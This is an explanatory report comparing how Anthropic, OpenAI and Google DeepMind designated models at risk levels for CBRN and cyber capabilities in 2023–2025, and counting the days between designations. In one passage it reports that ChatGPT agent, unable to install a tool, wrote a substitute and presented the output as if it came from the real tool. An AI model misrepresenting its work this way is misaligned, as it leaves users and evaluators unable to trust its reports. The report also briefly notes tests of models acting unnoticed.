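# Time between frontier AI developers' risk-level designations, 2023 to 2025

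## What is a risk-level designation, and how does a developer make one?

A risk-level designation is an AI developer's public statement that it treats one of its models as having reached a named level, or a warning threshold, on a published scale of dangerous capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models (called frontier models), each keep such a scale. Each level is a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would require the company to adopt stronger safeguards, such as helping a person with little training to make a biological weapon.

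Anthropic published its scale first, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind with version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies agreed to write policies of this type. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

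### Why developers set thresholds in advance

In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), said that models improve overall at a fairly steady, predictable rate as computation increases. But he said nobody can predict well when a model will gain a particular skill, and some of those skills are dangerous. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous power that its makers had not planned.

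Anthropic said it would test its models at regular intervals as they grew. It also committed that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, it would not deploy that model or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to the danger of the organism under study. The company noted that the analogy fails in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs concern systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore defined only ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

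### The three scales as they stood in 2025

In the 14 May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an ASL is a set of safeguards. (Until October 2024 the term could also refer to a model.) Four capability thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for the automation of AI research, determine which set applies. A model that reaches the lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3, needs the ASL-3 safeguards. These must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, against criminals and most other non-state attackers.

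OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in force from 15 April, has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means that a model opens a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had no operational role in its work.

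Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2.0, 4 February 2025) sets CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment (the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control). The 2024 version had two CCLs for biology, one about amateurs making known agents and one about experts making new ones. The 2025 version has a single CCL for weapons, CBRN uplift 1, so there is no second weapons level from which to measure an interval.

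The biological thresholds closest to the models of 2025 compare as follows.

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "A low-resourced actor" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly assist" |
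| Toward what | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No year in the wording of the level |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, regards these as slight variations on one idea. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the shared core as whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. That is a fair summary, but the differences could change the date of a designation. OpenAI's threshold covers making the weapon but not deploying it. Anthropic's summary table adds deployment, while the detailed definition in the same document reads "obtaining, producing,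 or deploying", so any one of the three is enough. Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources rather than education, and it changed the description during the year. In version 3.0, as METR quotes it, the CCL covers "low to medium resourced actors" and depends on additional expected harm at severe scale.

The baselines also differ: OpenAI measures a model against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic against those available in 2023. OpenAI's comparison therefore counts help that other sources had begun to offer by 2023, which makes its threshold somewhat easier to reach, all else being equal.

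Designations are hard to compare across companies, though, because no company says how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment and that this may complicate comparison. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, objects that it is unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two companies could test identical models, apply their own wording in good faith, and announce the result months apart.

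### One designation, step by step

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) documents one designation, from test results to safeguards. ChatGPT agent browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. OpenAI designated it High in biology and chemistry.

Testing comes first. Before release OpenAI runs automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached a level. It can add slower work by human experts. For ChatGPT agent the testers used, among other things, a version trained not to refuse requests, since the question was what the model could do with its safeguards stripped away. The results were mixed:

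- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested but stayed below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates.
- SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
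- Seven invited experts found that it could speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. It also made errors that could cost a semi-experienced attacker months.

The company then has to compare such results with the threshold, but the scores alone can't settle whether a model has reached it, because no test in the set put novices in a laboratory to see whether they could make anything. OpenAI's framework therefore treats the indicative scores as one input to a "holistic judgment". In this case, OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

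OpenAI makes the decision internally. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which in this case recommended treating the release as High. Under the framework, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can also decide without the panel. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

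The risk level determines which safeguards are needed. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and placed two automated monitors around it. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether an answer is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. The company also bans the accounts of users who seek such material. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed a second report on these safeguards and found them sufficient.

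Finally, the developer publishes the designation, usually in a system card or model card, a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. The card for ChatGPT agent is dated 17 July 2025. Outsiders can count from that date, although the tests and the recommendation must have come earlier.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the same broad sequence, with different people in charge. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on a Capability Report. If they decide to deploy the model, they tell the board and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When a Google DeepMind model reaches a warning threshold, the company assesses it more closely and writes a response plan, which a governance body such as its AGI Safety Council must approve.

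### Present, not ruled out, or near

Developers use risk-level designations to make three different claims, based on different evidence. News coverage often reduces these to the claim that a model "reached" a level.

A developer may assert that a model has the capability. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group can determine that a model has crossed a threshold. This would require strong evidence, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it unlikely that any single evaluation could be enough.

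More cautiously, a developer may state that it cannot rule the capability out. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it acts as though the model had passed it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot exclude the risk to its satisfaction. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic said that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if the model did not. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4, covered in the same system card, stayed under ASL-2. OpenAI similarly wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The designations of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are precautionary.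 They show that the developer could not rule the capability out, and the model may have gained it earlier, later or not at all.

The remaining claim is that a model has crossed a warning threshold. Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations, each with an "alert threshold" set below the CCL. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. Google's 2025 statements about its Gemini models report alerts of this kind, so the models may still have been below the CCL.

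How far below the CCL a developer sets its alert is partly a design choice. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it wanted the alert to come before a model was within a sixfold increase in effective compute of the CCL, or within three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Effective compute is a measure of progress that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimates that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8 times, or about 11.8 times together. At that pace a sixfold increase takes log 6 ÷ log 11.8 = 0.73 years, or about 265 days. This is only a rough estimate, because the two companies define effective compute differently and the pace may have changed since. But a gap of roughly three to nine months between alert and CCL is enough to make comparisons between companies unreliable. If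 Google reports an alert in the same month that Anthropic activates ASL-3, their models are not necessarily equally capable.

### What the spacing is for

The number of days between designations matters because safeguards take time to build. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a binding constraint within a year or two. Amodei said the teams responsible for security, misuse and testing had greatly increased their hiring so they would have a reasonable chance of being ready.

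In 2025, developers faced the same problem at the next level. Anthropic expected its next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4 safeguards, but had not yet published what those would contain. OpenAI had no standard for Critical models either, and its framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has one. A company must therefore use the time between levels to define the safeguards as well as build them. Developers can gain time by starting early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began to implement ASL-3 while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require it. In such cases, the interval between designations is shorter than the time the developer had to prepare.

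The levels are also not evenly spaced, and nothing in their definitions makes one company's steps the same size as the other's. Anthropic's CBRN-3 concerns a person with a basic scientific education. CBRN-4 concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme, which Anthropic defines as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the performance of a world-class, state-backed team. OpenAI's High level concerns novices making known threats, while Critical concerns experts making new ones, or a model that can complete the work without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. The levels may also change over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Anthropic now describes a model as having "CB-1" capabilities, a label absent from the 2025 scale.

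## Which designations were made from 2023 to 2025, and on what dates?

Until the spring of 2025, none of the three companies had placed a model above the lower levels of its scale. Then, between late April and 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported an alert threshold for cyberattacks, Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI declared its first High model, and Google DeepMind reported a second alert, for CBRN weapons. The table lists these designations, the earlier, lower ratings, and the main later models at the same level. "First" marks the first model that a developer placed at a level in a given domain, and "repeat" marks a later one.

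| Date | Developer | Model | Domain | Level | Kind of statement | First or repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Claude models then in use | All | ASL-2 | Baseline, set with the scale itself | Starting point |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Rating | First |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | CBRN | Medium | Rating | First |
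| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | Model autonomy | Medium | Rating | First |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN | ASL-2 | Need for ASL-3 ruled out | Repeat |
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI | Deep research | CBRN | Medium | Rating, with a warning that High was near | Repeat |
| 25 February 2025 | OpenAI | Deep research | Cybersecurity | Medium | Rating | First |
| 28 April 2025 (probable), 9 May at the latest | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert for Cyber Uplift 1 | Warning, CCL not reached | First |
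| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | ASL-3 | Precautionary | First |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary | First |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert for CBRN Uplift 1 | Warning, CCL not ruled out | First |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cybersecurity | Alert for Cyber Uplift 1 | Warning, CCL not reached | Repeat |
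| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | CBRN | ASL-3 | Same safeguards as Opus 4 | Repeat |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary | Repeat |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CBRN | ASL-3 | Safeguards applied | Repeat |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert for Cyber Uplift 1 | Warning, CCL not reached | Repeat |
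| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | CBRN | ASL-3 | Safeguards applied, ASL-4 ruled out | Repeat |

The table omits some repeated designations, such as OpenAI's Medium ratings for the full version of o1 and for GPT-4.5. The first entry, 19 September 2023, differs from the others because it is the date the scale began. Anthropic wrote ASL-2 to fit models it already had, so the date does not show when a model first met the description.

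### Anthropic

Every Claude model that Anthropic released before May 2025 ran under ASL-2. At that level, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about CBRN weapons and defended the weights against opportunistic theft.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 under ASL-2, having judged it to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and in trials it had given people some uplift, meaning extra help beyond what they could do without it. Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, it decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model, which turned out to be Opus 4, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and expected the safeguards to need several rounds of improvement.

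Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains the test results. Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which can establish that a model falls below a capability threshold if it does badly, and rule-in tests, which aim to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder because they usually require a trial with human participants. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for these two models. Opus 4 did well on them, which left it unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold.

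Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests. Some versions did better in biology and others in cybersecurity. To be cautious, the company included the scores from all versions in its Capability Report. This makes a designation somewhat more likely than testing only the released model would.

The main results for biology, with the limits Anthropic had set, were as follows.

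| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in a trial of weapons planning | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant additional risk from 5 times | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3; above 0.80 rules it in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | As for task 1 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
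| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts | More than 80% of 33 questions (27) | 18 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for people with Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with Opus 4. Uplift is the average score with a model divided by the control group's average, so for Opus 4 it is 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5.

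That result was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the company concluded that it was too close to rule out ASL-3. This caution was reasonable because the control group's average of 25% had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Had the true figure been 22%, the same 63% would have given an uplift of 63 ÷ 22 = 2.86, which is over the limit. On the other hand, every participant made critical errors, including those who had Opus 4. Anthropic also considers a written plan a poor proxy for a real attempt, which would require materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

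The virology tasks gave the clearest sign of change. They require a model to correctly complete every step of acquiring a dangerous virus, designing molecular sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in limit on one task and scored between the two limits on the other. Most of the improvement on the first task came from sequence design.

The models scored similarly on tests of knowledge, by contrast. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 on Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons, and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. A set of virology questions with images was also no longer useful as a warning, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. Question-and-answer tests alone would have given Anthropic little reason to treat Opus 4 differently from its predecessor.

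Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days trying to get the models to help with weapons. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

Together, these findings led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It ruled out the need for ASL-4 with more confidence, because Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks and could not complete them consistently. Expert testers also thought the model was unlikely to give other experts substantial help in developing new weapons.

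Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although both of its virology scores fell in the range Anthropic had set for further evaluation. Anthropic relied more on the planning trial and on Deloitte's finding that the model resembled Sonnet 3.7. The trial was a weak point in the case for ASL-2 because participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more tests and did not expect them to change the result.

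The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the evidence Anthropic published concerns biology. The company ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes for AI safety. It relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency shares only general findings with Anthropic, which does not publish them. The new classifiers for detecting dangerous conversations also covered only biological weapons at first.

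Anthropic released three more large models under ASL-3 in 2025: Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October, remained under ASL-2. By the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer presented ASL-3 as a provisional step that it might reverse. It determined that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4 or the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence.

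### OpenAI

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated models in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It gave its first Medium rating to GPT-4o, in a system card dated 8 August 2024. OpenAI rated the model borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three areas.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and rated it Medium for CBRN risk. A Medium CBRN rating meant that a model gave experts meaningfully better help. OpenAI had found that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the added danger limited because these experts already knew a great deal. It also judged that the model couldn't enable non-experts to make a threat, since that takes practical laboratory skill. The rating is therefore a weaker claim than ASL-3 or the later High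 designation, which both concern people with only basic training.

Two more areas reached Medium early in 2025. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for model autonomy on 31 January. It then rated deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, Medium in all four areas. Deep research went on sale on 2 February, but its system card is dated 25 February. The CBRN rating was a repeat, but OpenAI warned that several biology tests indicated its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross that threshold soon.

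On 16 April, a day after its new framework took effect, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini and judged that neither had reached High in any area. OpenAI issued two warnings that a threshold was approaching before it declared one crossed on 17 July.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's evidence was mixed, as the virology and protocol scores described earlier show. Other results fit the same pattern of small or uneven gains:

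- OpenAI asked long questions about the five stages of making a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Both the agent and o3 with web access scored above 20% at every stage.
- A set of multiple-choice questions covered practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. All the models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
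- Seven invited experts gave the agent an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. It did better at explaining and troubleshooting than at carrying out tasks with software tools, where it sometimes stopped early or hit technical faults.

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group compared the agent with o3 in more detail. According to OpenAI, they found that it performed roughly as well as o3, but better on tasks that rewarded finding and combining many sources. The testers considered some of its abilities on those tasks qualitatively new. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly. It also partly succeeded at a simulated task that involved bypassing an established control to obtain a pathogen, and it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In another task, the agent could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote a substitute and presented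 the output as if it had come from the real tool.

These tests had limitations. Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent began answering after one short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches, and it scored below o3 on two sets of questions. SecureBio also used small sets of questions that it had chosen by hand. Web access was another problem, because a model that finds answers online may score well without having the skill being tested. When OpenAI released o3, it had reported a score of 43% on the laboratory protocol questions, just above the experts' median of 42%. After OpenAI removed more of the answers that a model could look up, o3 fell below the median.

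The evidence of a step up from o3 was therefore fairly thin, and most of it concerned information retrieval. OpenAI did not claim otherwise, and relied on the combined effect of several small improvements. This is a sensible reason for precaution, but it does not show which model crossed the threshold. The same reasoning could have supported a High designation for o3 three months earlier, or for a later model.

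OpenAI was more definite about the agent's limits. Experts from Signature Science, a life sciences and national security company, tried to use it to devise new biological threats. They found it could summarise published work on the subject but gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and they rated none of the sessions Critical.

The agent remained below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 hacking puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and it performed about as well as o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also built a simulated network resembling a small online retailer's. None of the models got far without help, but they could finish the attack when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code.

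OpenAI repeated the High designation for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, again as a precaution. It again said it lacked definitive evidence of the capability. It applied the same level to later models in the GPT-5 series. By the end of 2025 it had declared no model High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and none Critical in any area.

### Google DeepMind

All of Google DeepMind's 2025 designations were alerts. The date of the earliest one has to be reconstructed because Google revised the document that contained it.

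Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and published the original edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, Google said it had tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results for dangerous capabilities and promised a separate report soon. TIME criticised the brevity of the safety section and gave 28 April as the date of a fuller account. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, also dates an update of the card to 28 April and says the update mentioned "third party external testers".

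The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1 but not the CCL itself. Two details suggest that the 28 April edition already contained this statement. First, the phrase about external testers belongs, in the 9 May edition, to a section on dangerous capabilities that the 16 April edition lacks. Second, Google labelled parts of that section as updates for a new version of the model, numbered 05-06, and corrected a chart of earlier results, so it had very likely published those results already. The alert therefore probably became public on 28 April, and certainly by 9 May. This eleven-day uncertainty matters when the intervals between designations are short.

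Cyber Uplift 1 describes a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. To estimate this, Google used a set of hacking challenges it calls a key skills benchmark. The challenges cover four parts of an attack: gathering information, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Their difficulty ranges from college student to experienced professional level. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. Google concluded that a revision in the next few months might reach Cyber Uplift 1, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

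The results for the models that reached the alert in 2025 were as follows.

| Model | Key skills: easy | Key skills: medium | Key skills: hard | Separate set of hard hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May version) | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 13 |
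| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | 11 of 12 | Retired |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Google made a few of the key skills challenges more realistic and therefore harder before it tested Deep Think, and it allowed different numbers of attempts for different models. Even so, the alert covers models that range from one that solved a third of the hard challenges to one that solved nearly all of them. A reader who saw only the word "alert" in the spring and again in November would miss most of that change.

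Gemini 2.5 Pro had not triggered an alert for weapons. Google found in the spring that the model gave detailed and accurate answers and might lower barriers at several stages of an attack. But it did not consistently help with the steps where an attacker would be most likely to fail. A user who asked the right questions could also get much of the information from Gemini 2.0.

That changed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google ran its full set of evaluations because the model differed so much from earlier ones, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think outscored every earlier Gemini model on multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry. Its answers to open questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they did not guide a user through all of the difficult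 steps.

Google based its decision mainly on the judgment of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios as someone with few resources would. They estimated how much the model would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they judged that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Outside groups that tested the model separately had only interim results when Google made the decision. They found better planning and some specific, usable technical help, but also inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice.

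The resulting statement went further than the cyber alert. Google said it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons, and needed more study to decide. It released the model with additional safeguards, including monitoring of use, human review of suspicious conversations and the power to disable accounts. The statement is close in substance to the precautionary designations of Opus 4 in May and ChatGPT agent in July, and is the most comparable of Google's 2025 statements with the other companies' designations.

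Deep Think did not reach the alert threshold in Google's other areas. It averaged 0.96 on a set of machine learning research tasks, where 1 is the score of a carefully written human solution, but this was still below the threshold. In tests related to deceptive alignment, it solved 3 of 11 challenges about awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 about acting without being noticed.

Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the weapons CCL. It reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, that further analysis had confirmed this. It also found that Gemini 3 Pro, whose entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is dated 18 November, had not reached even the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Deep Think is the only first arrival in the table for which the developer resolved its uncertainty downward and then found that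 its next leading model fell below the same alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro was not generally weaker than Deep Think in biology. It improved on a set of laboratory questions, especially those about cloning DNA, and showed no statistically significant change in virology. But Google DeepMind had changed its standard. Under version 3.0 of its framework, introduced on 22 September, the company assessed how much additional harm a model might cause in the real world, whereas before it had looked mainly at capability. Experts found that Gemini 3 Pro did little more than save time for people with low or medium resources. Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3 Pro. The new standard may well be better, but Google's reports do not include a test of Deep Think's alert under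 the new rules, so it is unclear whether Deep Think would have triggered an alert in November or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered one in August.

Google DeepMind kept the cyber alert for Gemini 3 Pro, concluding that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on the original benchmark but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google therefore made two designations for the first time in 2025, and only the cyber alert carried over to the next generation of models.

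### Other developers

xAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had each published a safety policy by the end of 2025, but none appears to have announced that a model had reached a higher named level. Amazon tested Nova Premier, then its most capable model, against its own thresholds that year and judged it safe to release. xAI added filters to Grok 4 to block requests about biological and chemical weapons, without declaring that the model had reached a level that required them. The absence of a designation from these companies is poor evidence that their models were less capable, since the policies differ and a company may strengthen its safeguards without announcing a level at all.

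## How long were the intervals between them?

The intervals between these designations range from 15 days to more than 600, mostly because of how one chooses the two dates. There are four sensible ways to do it:

- across developers, from one company's designation to the next company's;
- from the day a company published its framework to its first designation at a higher level;
- within one company and one domain, from one level to the next;
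- by kind of statement, counting only to a designation in which the developer made a particular claim, such as that a model has the capability.

| Counting rule | From | To | Arithmetic | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across developers | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 9 + 30 + 17 | 56 |
| Across developers | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | 14 + 1 | 15 |
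| From framework | Anthropic's policy, 19 September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 366 + 245 | 611 |
| From framework | OpenAI's framework, 18 December 2023 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 366 + 211 | 577 |
| From framework | Google DeepMind's framework, 17 May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | 365 + 76 | 441 |
| Within one developer and domain | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 110 + 198 | 308 |
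| By kind of statement | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 9 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 24 | 186 |

Each count excludes the first day and includes the last. Each framework sum starts with the number of days to the same date a year later and adds the remaining days. Two of them start with 366 because that first year includes 29 February 2024. The 308 days consist of 110 in 2024 and 198 in 2025.

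### Across developers

The designations compared under this rule are those of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think. Each company made its designation because it could not rule out that its model had a dangerous weapons capability. Google DeepMind later formally labeled such models "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level).

The three companies were reaching roughly the same threshold, so the intervals of 56 and 15 days measure how closely they followed one another to it. They don't indicate how long any of the companies would need to reach the next threshold.

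The two intervals average 35.5 days, but this average depends on how many companies publish designations, so it is not a reason to expect a new level of danger every five weeks. If a fourth developer had announced a similar model between 22 May and 1 August, the same 71 days would have contained three intervals averaging about 24 days, with no change in the pace of AI progress.

The dates also don't establish which company first had a model at the relevant risk level. About three months earlier, each had published a finding that a model was below that level. OpenAI's finding is in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.

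| Developer | Finding below the level | Designation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 92 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28 April or 9 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | 95 or 84 |

All three periods include 9 to 22 May. If the findings are correct, all three companies could have first had such a model in that fortnight, in any order.

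The delay between testing and publication also varies. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of its o1 models from the beginning of August 2024, more than a month before it published the system card on 12 September (OpenAI, 2024). METR received o1-preview itself on 3 September, nine days before publication. Differences of this size could easily account for a 15-day interval.

If designations in any domain count, Google DeepMind was the first of the three companies to report a warning in 2025, rather than the last. Its alert for cyberattacks probably came on 28 April, 24 days before Anthropic designated Opus 4. If it came on 9 May, the interval was 13 days.

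Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, which also weakens the 15-day figure. The date of the 1 August warning can still be used to measure when companies raised concerns, but it is a poor guide to when their models became dangerous.

### From a framework to the first higher designation

The intervals were 611 days for Anthropic, 577 for OpenAI and 441 for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had the shortest interval even though it was the last of the three to make its weapons designation, because it published its framework much later than the others. It published 241 days after Anthropic and made its designation 71 days after Anthropic, so its interval was 170 days shorter. OpenAI published 90 days after Anthropic and made its designation 56 days after, so its interval was 34 days shorter than Anthropic's.

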